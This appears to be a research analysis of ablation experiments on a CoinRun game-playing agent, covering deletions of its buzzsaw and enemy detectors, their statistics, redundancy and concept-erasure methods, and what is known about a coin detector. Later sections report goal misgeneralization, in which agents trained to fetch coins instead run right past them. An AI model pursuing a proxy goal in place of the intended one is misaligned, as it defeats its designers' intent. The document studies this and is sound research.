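Hiding an object in a photograph is awkward because something has to fill the gap, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that removing parts of an image gives the network inputs unlike those it learned from. In CoinRun, removing a buzzsaw from the frame leaves ordinary scenery, which was common in the agent's training. Setting the buzzsaw channel to zero creates a less familiar input for the later layers. Zero is a common value for that channel, but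 in normal play it rarely occurs while other channels carry a buzzsaw's edges and colours, and the later layers never learned to handle that combination.

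## What happened when the buzzsaw and enemy detectors were deleted?

Each deletion made the agent far more likely to die from the object whose detector was gone. Without its buzzsaw detector, the agent died at buzzsaws in 1,276 of 10,000 levels, up from 37. Without its detector for left-moving enemies, it ran into them in 469 levels, up from 16. Most other kinds of failure hardly changed, but deleting the enemy detector also led to many more deaths from right-moving enemies.

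Hilton and colleagues tested three agents: the original, one without the buzzsaw detector, and one without the detector for left-moving enemies. Each played 10,000 levels, and the researchers sorted the failures by the object the character hit. "Multiple or other" covers the remaining failures, which presumably include falls into lava and levels where time ran out. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, with the number of levels in brackets.

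| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other | All failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% (37) | 0.16% (16) | 0.12% (12) | 0.08% (8) | 0.73% (73) |
| Buzzsaw detector deleted | 12.76% (1,276) | 0.16% (16) | 0.08% (8) | 0.05% (5) | 13.05% (1,305) |
| Left-moving-enemy detector deleted | 0.36% (36) | 4.69% (469) | 0.97% (97) | 0.07% (7) | 6.09% (609) |

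The two edited agents still finished about 87% and 94% of levels. Each edit is also a check on the other. Deleting the enemy detector did not cause more deaths at buzzsaws (36 against 37), as we would expect if removing any important channel simply made the agent clumsy.

The percentages depend on how hard the levels were, and Hilton and colleagues do not give the mix of difficulties. During training, the game picks each of its three difficulties equally often, but the standard test command in the code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues archived uses only high-difficulty levels. A different mix might explain why the original agent failed one level in 137 here but, according to Hilton and colleagues elsewhere, around one in 200. Comparisons between rows are safer, as long as all three agents faced the same mix.

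### How certain are the differences?

The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count. The original agent's 37 buzzsaw deaths therefore have a standard error of about 6, or 0.06 percentage points. The 1,276 deaths after the deletion have a standard error of about 33.

Buzzsaw deaths rose about 34-fold (95% confidence interval roughly 25 to 48), and deaths from left-moving enemies rose about 29-fold (interval roughly 18 to 48). Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the original agent, which died so rarely that a few more or fewer deaths would change the ratio a lot. The intervals overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that one deletion had a larger relative effect than the other.

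The next table shows how many more levels each edited agent failed than the original did, with the standard error of the difference. The standard errors are calculated by treating the three sets of levels as independent samples.

| Detector deleted | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buzzsaw | +1,239 ± 34 | 0 ± 6 | −4 ± 4 | −3 ± 4 |
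| Left-moving enemy | −1 ± 9 | +453 ± 22 | +85 ± 10 | −1 ± 4 |

Hilton and colleagues write that the edits had "no statistically measurable effects" on the agent's other abilities. This is true of the buzzsaw deletion, where deaths from causes other than buzzsaws went from 36 to 29, a difference smaller than its standard error of 8.

The test could still have missed a small side effect. With 10,000 levels per agent, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36 such deaths to 64, but would probably have missed a rise to 45. Even a rise to 64 would add only 0.28 percentage points to the rate of these deaths, so any harm to the agent's other survival skills was small in absolute terms.

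That is an unusually sensitive test for an edited agent. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes weight edits to a network that controls a robot, where trials are much harder to collect. The unedited network succeeded in 14 of 16 trials, but in only 8 when the researchers repeated the same 16 starting conditions. With 256 pairs of trials, a comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 10 percentage points or more. Much smaller changes are detectable in CoinRun because its levels take little compute to run and the original agent rarely fails.

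The percentages in the table are shares of levels, though, and a level can contain several buzzsaws or none. If every level had exactly three buzzsaws that the character had to pass, an agent that failed 12.76% of levels would hit each one only about 4.4% of the time. For the same reason, the higher figure for buzzsaws (12.76% against 4.69%) doesn't mean that the buzzsaw deletion blinded the agent more thoroughly. There may be more buzzsaws than left-moving enemies. Hilton and colleagues ran the invisible-buzzsaw control, in which the original agent died at buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels, but they report no version with invisible enemies, so it's impossible to tell from these data how close 4.69% comes to complete blindness.

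### Why did more right-moving enemies kill the agent?

The claim of no measurable side effects, as stated, does not fit the enemy deletion. Deaths from right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97. If the deletion had not affected these deaths, the two agents should have had about 54 each. The actual split is eight standard errors away from that, which is too far to be explained by chance.

Hilton and colleagues note on their chart that moving enemies can change direction. They don't spell out the explanation, but presumably the edited agent ignores an enemy walking left towards the character and jumps at a moment when it will land on the enemy. The enemy would then turn round while the character is in the air, and the death would count as one caused by a right-moving enemy, even though the agent's mistake was to ignore a left-moving one.

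Enemies routinely turn around in the game. *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the guide to the later Procgen version, describes enemies that "pace back and forth". The character usually arrives from the left, so it often reaches an enemy's territory at the left end, where the enemy turns from left to right. Buzzsaws never move, which would explain why deleting the buzzsaw detectors had no similar spillover.

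The deletion caused 538 extra deaths from enemies. The enemy was moving right in 85 of them, about one in six, so it would have to turn between the mistake and the collision about that often. This would happen if, for instance, enemies walked 60 steps between turns and the fatal mistake came 10 steps before the collision. Those two numbers are invented, but the real ones are easy to measure.

The detector might also respond to some right-moving enemies, in which case its label is too narrow. Left-moving and right-moving enemies look much the same, and a network that relies on small pixel patterns could confuse them. Or later layers might combine the signals for the two, so that losing one makes the other less useful. The network has a separate direction for the agent or enemies moving right, which the edit barely changed, but later layers may not use it independently.

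These explanations make different predictions:

- If turning is the whole explanation, the extra deaths should come shortly after an enemy turns. An enemy that moves right the whole time it is in view should be no more dangerous to the edited agent than to the original.
- If the detector also responds to right-moving enemies, its channel should be active in frames that contain no left-moving enemy, and some of the extra deaths should involve enemies that never turned.
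- If later layers need both signals, the extra deaths should involve frames with enemies moving in both directions.

A researcher could check this without any new training, because the game's code is public and Hilton and colleagues released the weights of the edited agents. The researcher could record every enemy's direction at every step, then find the last frame before each collision in which the original and edited networks gave clearly different action probabilities. The turning explanation requires the enemy to be moving left in that frame. A simpler test would change the game so that enemies only move right. If the edited agent still died more often than the original, turning could not be the reason.

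If turning explains the rise, the deletion was as selective as Hilton and colleagues say, and the categories misclassified some deaths. If the detector responds to enemies moving in either direction, the agent lost more than the label "enemy moving left" covers.

### What does a count of deaths leave out?

Most changes in how the agent plays would not appear in the table. An edited agent could jump over empty ground, hesitate before every box or walk back and forth, and still complete the level if it reached the coin within the time limit, which is at least twice what a good agent needs. An agent that took 200 steps instead of 100 would complete just as many levels, although the discounted reward it was trained to maximise would fall from about 0.90 to 0.82. The low numbers under "multiple or other" suggest that neither edited agent often got stuck until time ran out, provided that the category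 includes such failures.

*How Do You Act?* (2020) reports the same problem in networks that control simulated poles and carts. On a balancing task, the agent scored just as well with 30% of the first layer's units switched off. When the task also required swinging the pole up, most deletions in the first layer lowered the score. An unchanged score on an easy task may therefore be a poor measure of how much an edit changed the network.

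The count also gives no information about the value function, which Hilton and colleagues used to select the detectors. If a buzzsaw lowers the agent's chance of success, deleting its detector should usually raise the value estimate in frames with a buzzsaw. The edited agent should then overestimate its chance of success, because its value function learned to predict the success of an agent that could see buzzsaws, and the edit would not correct for the new weakness. Hilton and colleagues could have tested both predictions by running the original and edited networks on the same saved frames, but they report no such comparison.

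Deaths from one hazard can also reduce deaths from another. If a level has a buzzsaw in the middle and an enemy near the coin, an agent that dies at the buzzsaw never meets the enemy. So an edit could make the agent slightly worse at dodging enemies without changing the number of deaths they cause.

The invisible-buzzsaw control gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. It used the unedited network, yet deaths from other causes fell from 36 to 15, probably because so many levels ended early. Deleting the buzzsaw detectors added about two-fifths as many buzzsaw deaths as the control did. If other deaths fall in proportion, they should have dropped by about 8, to 28, and the actual figure was 29. That fits an edit with no side effects, but the numbers are so small that a modest side effect would fit too. Running the edited agent on levels without buzzsaws would be a cleaner test, because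 no buzzsaw could end a level before the agent reached the other hazards.

The object that kills the character is not always the reason it died. In one of the original agent's failures, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, accidentally stepped off a box and landed on an enemy. This counts as an enemy death when failures are sorted by collision, although the mistake was about the controls. An edited agent might likewise see an enemy, dodge it correctly and land on a buzzsaw it can't see. A few such cases make no difference to the main result, because the increases were 34-fold and 29-fold, but they matter more for the small numbers in the other columns.

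### Would another network give the same result?

Hilton and colleagues report two deletions, both in the same trained network. The standard errors above account for randomness in the levels and in the agent's choice of actions, but not for differences between training runs.

Overall performance seems to vary little between agents. When Cobbe and colleagues trained five IMPALA agents on unlimited levels, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.13 that testing on 10,000 levels would produce alone. But agents with the same score can differ internally. Another network might spread its buzzsaw signal over two or three channels, so deleting one would do much less damage.

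Hilton's group could have tested this on the 14 agents from their study of training variety. They released the agents' weights but don't report deleting features from any of the agents. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the two original deletions either.

The closest experiment to deleting the buzzsaw and enemy detectors is in *Saliency as causality*, the unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with a memory. Whenever the agent's memory moved in the direction that seemed to represent buzzsaws, the researchers moved it in the direction for boxes instead. An agent that mistook buzzsaws for harmless boxes should jump onto them. According to the draft, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the draft has only a placeholder for the statistics. Even complete statistics would not show what deletion alone does, because the swap both removes a buzzsaw signal and adds a false box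 signal, and either could cause the extra jumps.

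## Why could the edited agent still avoid many buzzsaws?

The edited agent had no buzzsaw detector but kept part of its ability to avoid buzzsaws. As a control, Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, which then died at them in 32.20% of 10,000 levels. The edited agent, playing with visible buzzsaws, died at them in 12.76%.

An agent that can't see buzzsaws still gets through about two-thirds of levels without dying at one. Presumably some levels have no buzzsaw in the way, and sometimes the character jumps over one by luck. The right baseline for the edited agent's rate of buzzsaw deaths is therefore the 32.20% of an agent that can't see them, not 100%.

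### How blind was the agent?

The original agent died at visible buzzsaws in 0.37% of levels, so the deletion took it this far towards complete blindness:

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%

The sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

Because these are shares of levels, the answer also depends on how many buzzsaws a level contains. If every level has n buzzsaws and the agent hits each one with probability q, it dies in a share 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of levels. Solving for q gives the chance of hitting a single buzzsaw:

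| Buzzsaws per level | Original agent | Detector deleted | Buzzsaws invisible | Share of full blindness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37% | 12.76% | 32.20% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 4.4% | 12.1% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 35% |

So the estimate stays between roughly 35% and 40% if buzzsaws are spread evenly over the levels, and drops a little if they are bunched together. For example, it would be about 32% with three buzzsaws in half the levels and none in the rest.

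Hilton and colleagues also tried repeating the edit. They made the agent at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered. An agent that blind would die at buzzsaws in about 16% of levels. They describe this attempt as brief and do not report which abilities suffered. They conclude only that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the feature they deleted.

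### Where could the remaining signal come from?

The control largely rules out the possibility that the edited agent avoids buzzsaws just by recognising the kinds of places where the game puts them. Making a buzzsaw invisible leaves its surroundings in the picture, so if the surroundings were enough to make the agent jump, they would have helped the original agent with invisible buzzsaws just as much. They can explain the gap between 12.76% and 32.20% only in combination with something from the visible buzzsaw, such as a faint trace that the network acts on only where buzzsaws typically appear.

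If the deleted detector is a single channel that outputs zero when there is no buzzsaw, the gap has to come from how the other 31 channels respond to a drawn buzzsaw.

One of those channels could be a second detector. An obvious candidate is the direction that Hilton and colleagues labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Hilton later noted that the network often uses this feature for platforms without buzzsaws, even though all of its strongest examples contain a buzzsaw. Deleting the feature might therefore make the agent worse at landing on platforms, which would be consistent with the trouble with repeated editing. A later agent for the game *Heist* also had channels shared between objects.

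The agent could also have a second detector that the search missed because it affects the policy much more than the value function. Computing attributions for the action scores would be an easy way to look for one.

The edited network may instead have weak traces of buzzsaws in many channels, with no second detector. A channel for the edges of boxes might respond slightly to the edge of a buzzsaw, and another might respond to its colour. These traces could even make the network treat a buzzsaw as some other obstacle. The agent would then jump over it even though no channel specifically detects buzzsaws.

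Finally, the deleted direction may have been slightly wrong, since NMF is not designed to find the direction that best separates frames with buzzsaws from frames without them.

### When does deleting a direction delete the information?

Researchers who remove concepts such as gender or grammar from language models have studied this problem in detail. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers, which only compute weighted sums, cannot detect a concept if and only if the average activations are the same for every class. With two classes, such as "buzzsaw" and "no buzzsaw", one deletion is enough if it removes the difference between the two averages.

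Suppose a layer has three channels, with average activations of (1, 0, 1) without a buzzsaw and (1.5, 5, 2) with one. The second channel looks like the buzzsaw detector. Deleting it gives

(1, 0, 1) without a buzzsaw and (1.5, 0, 2) with one

so a later layer can still tell the two apart using the first and third channels. The difference between the original averages is (0.5, 5, 1). Deleting that direction instead turns both averages into about (0.97, −0.29, 0.94), and nothing is left for a linear classifier to use. The two directions are only about 13 degrees apart, so a direction can look almost right and still leave a usable signal behind.

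*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of deletion on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. A single deletion along the difference between averages hid gender from linear classifiers, while an earlier method needed 10 to 15.

That earlier method comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It trains a classifier to detect the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. Ravfogel's group found that one round was not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

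These results apply only partly to CoinRun. Layer 3a's convolution is linear, so the condition on averages applies to its weighted sums. But the rest of the network is not linear, so it could detect patterns that a linear classifier would miss.

Different parts of a buzzsaw can also produce different mixtures of channels in layer 2b, since one position may cover its centre and the next only its left edge. Haghighatkhah and colleagues' method needs one fewer deletion than there are classes, so removing the distinctions between "centre", "left edge", "right edge" and "no buzzsaw" could take three deletions.

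However, Ravfogel's nonlinear network learned to find gender in the edited vectors, whereas the later layers of the CoinRun agent kept the weights they had learned before the edit. An experiment in *LEACE* suggests how much this can matter. It removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The gap between the classifier's success rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited data brought it back up to 0.158. Hilton and colleagues did not refit the agent, so whatever it used to avoid buzzsaws after the edit was already connected to its behaviour beforehand.

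### Why did repeated editing cause damage?

If the buzzsaw signal shares channels with platforms or boxes, each further deletion will also make the agent worse at handling those. But the damage could also come from deleting poorly chosen directions, in which case the 50% limit comes from the method, not the network.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found a clear case of such damage in BERT, a language model that predicts words. They removed information about grammatical relations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

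| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after random deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 94.1% | – |
| Repeated deletion (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Differences between averages | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |

Repeated deletion badly damaged the model, but random deletions did even more harm, so the drop can't be attributed to losing grammatical information. The 41 better-chosen deletions did much less harm, and nearly all of that harm was specific to the grammatical information.

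Hilton and colleagues report no comparison between their repeated edits and random deletions. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen channels would show how much damage to expect from losing that many channels, whichever they are. Whole channels make a fairer comparison than random mixtures of channels because the NMF directions are close to single channels.

### Could the later layers have compensated?

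Large language models sometimes make up for a deleted part without retraining, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, and other layers that normally reduce that word's score reduced it less. For deletions in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

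*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a newer explanation that makes this look less like repair. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the activation of one or two important neurons in language models that were judging statements true or false. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed in a straight line. If a component were a backup that switched on only after a failure, its contribution should have stayed flat at first and then jumped. They conclude that many of these components oppose the important neurons all the time, and that deleting the neurons merely removes this opposition.

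Something similar could happen in CoinRun, since deleting a detector can activate channels in layer 3a that it used to suppress. But this could only amplify information about buzzsaws that other channels still carry. In McGrath's model, skip connections let later layers receive signals that bypass the deleted part, whereas in the CoinRun network everything has to pass through layer 3a. If the deleted channel had been the only one to respond to buzzsaws, layer 3a would receive the same input with or without a buzzsaw in the frame, and no later layer could respond to the difference.

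Redundancy inside layer 2b is therefore a better explanation than self-repair alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that unchanged performance after a deletion doesn't show that the network ignored the deleted information, because a redundant copy may have preserved the behaviour. Deleting the buzzsaw detector had a large effect, so the agent clearly used it, but the size of that effect underestimates how much the agent relies on seeing buzzsaws.

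### How could an experiment separate the explanations?

A researcher could draw the same moment of play with and without the buzzsaw and run both images through the network. The difference in layer 2b activations would show what the buzzsaw adds to each channel, with the surroundings and the character's speed held fixed. Removing the deleted direction from this difference would leave the part of the buzzsaw's signal that still reaches layer 3a after the edit.

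| Explanation | What the remaining differences should look like | What should bring the agent close to full blindness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly wrong direction | The buzzsaw always changes the channels in about the same proportions | Deleting one corrected direction |
| Second detector | Mostly in one other channel, which varies separately from the deleted one | Removing the buzzsaw's effect on that channel |
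| Scattered traces | Small amounts in many channels, in varying proportions | Removing the effect on many channels at once |
| Trace plus surroundings | Any of the above | Moving buzzsaws to unusual places |

The differences would show only what information is available. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier could tell from BERT's activations, with 85% accuracy, whether a word began a phrase. Yet removing that information left BERT's word predictions about as accurate as before (94.2%, compared with 94.0% before the removal). The CoinRun agent might likewise ignore some of the traces.

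To find out which channels the edited agent uses to avoid buzzsaws, the researcher could let it play with visible buzzsaws while replacing one channel's activations, at every step, with those from the same frame without buzzsaws. Unlike a deletion, this keeps the channel's responses to platforms, boxes and everything else. As a check on the set-up, replacing all 32 channels should reproduce the control's 32.20% death rate. If replacing the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" channel alone brought the death rate close to that figure, that channel would be the second detector.

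The same replacements should be tried in the original agent, because a backup channel might matter little there but a great deal once the main detector is gone. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this pattern in a small network that classifies digits, where removing two units together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) notes that testing pairs or larger groups of units can quickly require too much computation. In CoinRun, though, only 31 channels need to be paired with the buzzsaw detector. Testing all 31 pairs on 10,000 levels each, at about 100 steps per level, would take about 31 million steps, less than 2% of the number used to train the agent.

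## What is known about the coin detector?

Hilton and colleagues found a direction in layer 2b that responds to coins and usually raises the value estimate, but they don't report deleting it. Their article describes only the two hazard edits. The released weights include the edited agents, but the article mentions no coin-blind agent among them. Later work doesn't seem to have deleted the coin direction either. *Saliency as causality* swapped the directions that represent buzzsaws, boxes and chasms in a different CoinRun agent, but did not do the same for coins.

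The evidence for the label "coin" consists of example patches, the sign of the attributions, and one frame in which the detector wrongly identified a background shape as a coin. Other researchers have since tested the label indirectly by moving the coin to new places in the level. Their results suggest that a network can detect coins even though the agent hardly ever steers towards them.

### What did agents do when the coin moved?

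Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had been rewarded for getting the coin, but their behaviour fits the goal of moving right. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

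jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the same project, also ran Hilton's published agent on the altered levels. It ignored the coin too, unless it happened to run into it. They give no count for this agent, so the check is informal, but Hilton accepted the conclusion. In a comment on the post, Hilton wrote that there is "no doubt" that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

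An agent can also get a moved coin by accident, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) measured how often this happens. They trained an agent in the same way as Langosco's group and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%.

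With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is about twelve standard errors, so it isn't chance. But the trained agent could produce this gap without seeking coins. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it only avoids enemies, lava and getting stuck, so it gets further and passes more coins. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

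Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Their agents reached the end without the coin slightly less often than this baseline predicts, even when every training level had its coin at the end. Seeing the coin may therefore influence the policy somewhat. However, the rate would also fall if an unfamiliar coin made the agent die or get stuck more often, because those attempts never reach the end.

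When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and more random placement helped further. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read its chart as showing that the 2% cut failures to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often, and guessed that they had learned that running right was not enough before they were skilled enough to do anything else.

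A rough calculation suggests why moving the coin in only 2% of training levels could matter. By Armstrong's figure, an agent that only runs right misses the coin in about 41% of levels where it has been moved. If 2% of training levels are changed this way, the agent would miss the reward in about 0.8% of all levels. Hilton's fully trained agent failed 0.73% of its levels for all reasons combined. Late in training, when the agent rarely dies, the moved coins could therefore account for about half of the reward still to be gained.

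This doesn't always work so easily. In a maze game, the same researchers trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

### What happened to the coin feature?

jbkjr and Langosco also applied Hilton's attribution tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they computed new directions from the altered levels, no single one detected coins regardless of the surroundings. Several had coins in their example patches, some together with buzzsaws and others together with coloured ground. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

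They then followed the value estimate through one attempt at a level. It may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. One attempt is weak evidence, but the later paper by Langosco and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their maps of how each pixel influenced the value showed a large influence from the end wall and only occasionally from the coin. The maps use plain gradients, whose signs were hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value), so Langosco's group relied only on the gradients' sizes. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

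None of this shows that the original coin label was wrong. The first of two problems Hilton raised with the comparison is that the altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, so they also lacked the velocity squares that the 2020 agent was trained with. This matters especially for the coin direction, which also responds to a white velocity square. Hilton pointed out that weights for both versions were released, so a researcher could separate the effects of the two changes.

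The second problem is that jbkjr and Langosco used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. NMF picks the directions that account for most of the attribution, so it could have left out the coin direction if that direction still had some attribution but less than before. Hilton suggested keeping the directions from the normal levels and computing their attributions on the altered ones, which would show how the original coin feature's attribution changed.

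If the coin detector's attribution did fall, the cause could be a lower activation, a lower average gradient, or both. For example, an activation of 3 and an average gradient of 0.01 give an attribution of 0.03. The attribution drops to 0.01 if the activation falls to 1 or if the gradient falls to about 0.0033. A lower activation means the detector itself responds less to a coin in the open, while a lower gradient means the later layers make less use of that response. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

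In training, the patch of the frame that affects a position in layer 2b would often contain the end wall as well as the coin. A channel that detects a coin beside a wall would therefore have produced the same kind of example patches as one that detects coins anywhere. Measuring the channel's activation on coins placed far from walls would show which of these it detects, without any edit to the network.

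### Why can't training separate the coin from the wall?

In the normal game, coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both give the same predictions, so the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

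More generally, if the coin adds c and the wall adds w, every pair with c + w = 2 fits equally well. The pairs differ only when someone separates the objects:

| What the network learned | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for coin, 1 for wall | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for coin, −1 for wall | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0.2 for coin, 1.8 for wall | +2 | +0.2 | +1.8 |

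The last row, added to the original example, resembles what Langosco's group saw. This could happen in a purely linear network whose weights start at zero, because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its input signal. If the wall's signal is three times as strong as the coin's, perhaps because a wall fills more of the frame, its weight grows three times as fast. Each feature's contribution is its weight times its signal, so the wall's contribution ends up nine times as large as the coin's. Real networks are more complicated, but Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal when these depend on features that are simpler or that the network is biased towards for other reasons.

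The correlation also means that the agent practically never has a coin behind it in training, since under the rules that Cobbe and colleagues set, a level ends as soon as the character touches the coin. Layer 2b uses the same filters everywhere in the frame, so it may well respond to a coin on the left. But the dense layers have separate weights for different parts of the frame, and training would not have adjusted those weights to link a coin on the left with moving left.

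An agent that jumps against the end wall with a coin behind it has failed to turn back for the coin, a task it never practised. This shows that it didn't learn a general goal of reaching coins, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent would change course for a coin ahead of it, on a ledge just above its path. Videos of another agent suggest that a fairly small change in training can be enough to teach an agent to collect coins wherever they are. That agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level.

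### Does the policy use what the value function uses?

The coin direction came from attributions to the value function, which has to predict how soon the agent will get the coin. The agent acts on the policy, which needs different information because it only has to choose between the available actions.

For hazards, these needs mostly coincide. A buzzsaw ahead lowers the chance of success and makes jumping much better than walking on. If the value is about 0.95 and walking on means certain death, the two actions differ in value by nearly 0.95. Training then strongly favors a policy that depends on the buzzsaw.

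When the coin is in its usual place, a coin detector is very useful for estimating value but may be of little use to the policy, except perhaps in the last few steps if the agent has to jump to reach the coin. The falsely detected coin raised the value estimate by 0.03, and a real coin coming into view could reasonably do the same, since it means that the end is near. But the best action is usually the one the agent was already taking. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a wasted step 20 steps from the coin lowers the value from about 0.980 to 0.979, so seeing the coin can change the value estimate about thirty times as much as wasting a step does.

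Langosco and colleagues found a split between the policy and the value function in their CoinRun agents. The value function responded to the wall at the end of the level, but experiments comparing "move to the wall" with "move right" as explanations of the agents' behaviour favoured "move right". They concluded that the policy had learned a direction, while the value function had learned a location.

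Anyone who looked only at value attributions would have named the wrong goal for this agent, and the same mistake is possible with the coin. A positive attribution is evidence that the value function uses the coin signal, but only a change in the agent's actions can show that the policy does. Deleting the buzzsaw and enemy features provided evidence from the agent's actions. No such evidence is available yet for the coin.

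### What should a coin deletion do?

The method needs no changes. A researcher would delete the coin direction and let the edited agent play both normal levels and levels with moved coins. The hypotheses predict the following:

| Hypothesis | Play on normal levels | Play on moved-coin levels | Value estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy steers by the coin | Little change, because moving right still leads to it | Fewer coins away from the main path | Probably lower when a coin is in view |
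| Only the value function uses the coin | No change | No change | Lower when a coin is in view |
| Neither output uses it much | No change | No change | Almost no change |
| The direction also carries speed | Worse jumps, more deaths | Worse jumps, more deaths | Changes at full speed, even without a coin |

The first two predictions about the value assume that the coin signal raises it. The size of the drop on normal levels would also show how the network had split the credit. In the toy example, if the split was equal, deleting the coin signal reduces the rise at the end of the level from 2 points to 1. If the coin signal had 3 points and the rest had −1, the value falls by 1 point instead.

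The last hypothesis can be true together with any of the others, and it is the most likely source of a misleading result. Deleting the coin direction would also remove its response to the white velocity square. If the edited agent then misjudged its jumps and collected fewer coins, it would appear to be blind to coins. Testing on levels with no visible coin would reveal this problem, because losing coin vision alone cannot change how the agent plays there. Removing the direction everywhere except in the top left corner would avoid the problem, but this requires changing the activations at every step, since a weight edit applies to the whole frame.

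The experiment also needs an invisible-coin control, in which the game doesn't draw the coin but still rewards the agent for touching it. If hiding the coin doesn't change the original agent's actions, a deletion can't show that the policy uses coins, however accurate the coin label is. Langosco's baseline suggests that the difference is small. If so, a coin deletion should have no effect on behaviour, and that result would be little evidence about whether the channel detects coins.

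An agent trained with moved coins in 2% of its levels would be more informative to test. It goes after coins, so its policy must use information about where they are. If deleting its coin direction made it run past coins while it still dodged hazards, the "coin" label would pass the same kind of test as the "buzzsaw" label. Researchers have run a similar experiment on the channels that respond to cheese in a maze agent.

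### Why is the completion rate a poor measure?

Counting failures worked for buzzsaws because an agent that fails to see one often dies. An agent that fails to see the coin at the end of a normal level still reaches it by running right. It could therefore complete over 99% of normal levels whether the edit had made it completely blind to coins or had missed the coin channel altogether.

Moving the coin helps less than one might expect. Suppose that an agent running right collects a share b of the moved coins by accident, and that it would deliberately fetch a share s of the rest. Leaving deaths aside, its completion rate is

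b + (1 − b)s

With Armstrong's figures, b is 0.555 and the trained agent's rate is 0.5913, so s is 0.0363 / 0.445, or about 8%. Even 8% is probably too high, because a skilled agent that survives longer should pass more coins by accident than the crude program did.

Deleting the coin detector can only affect the part that depends on s. If all of that part came from seeing coins, complete coin blindness would lower the completion rate by 3.63 points, from 59.13% to 55.50%. The buzzsaw deletion brought the agent about 39% of the way to blindness, and an equally partial coin deletion would lower the rate by 1.4 points. A comparison with 10,000 levels per agent has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 1.9 points, so it could easily miss a 1.4-point drop. With 50,000 levels per agent, it would have the same chance of detecting a drop of about 0.9 points.

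Even a successful coin-seeker doesn't stand out much on this measure. Armstrong and colleagues built one using ACE, an algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. ACE used images from 50 altered levels, without any reward, to produce two candidate goals that matched "go right" and "get the coin". A person chose between them by looking at one image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, using its own estimate of the chosen goal as the reward. It turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, but its completion rate was 71.70%, only 16.2 points above the crude program's. By the same formula, it fetched about 36% of the coins that it wouldn't have hit by accident.

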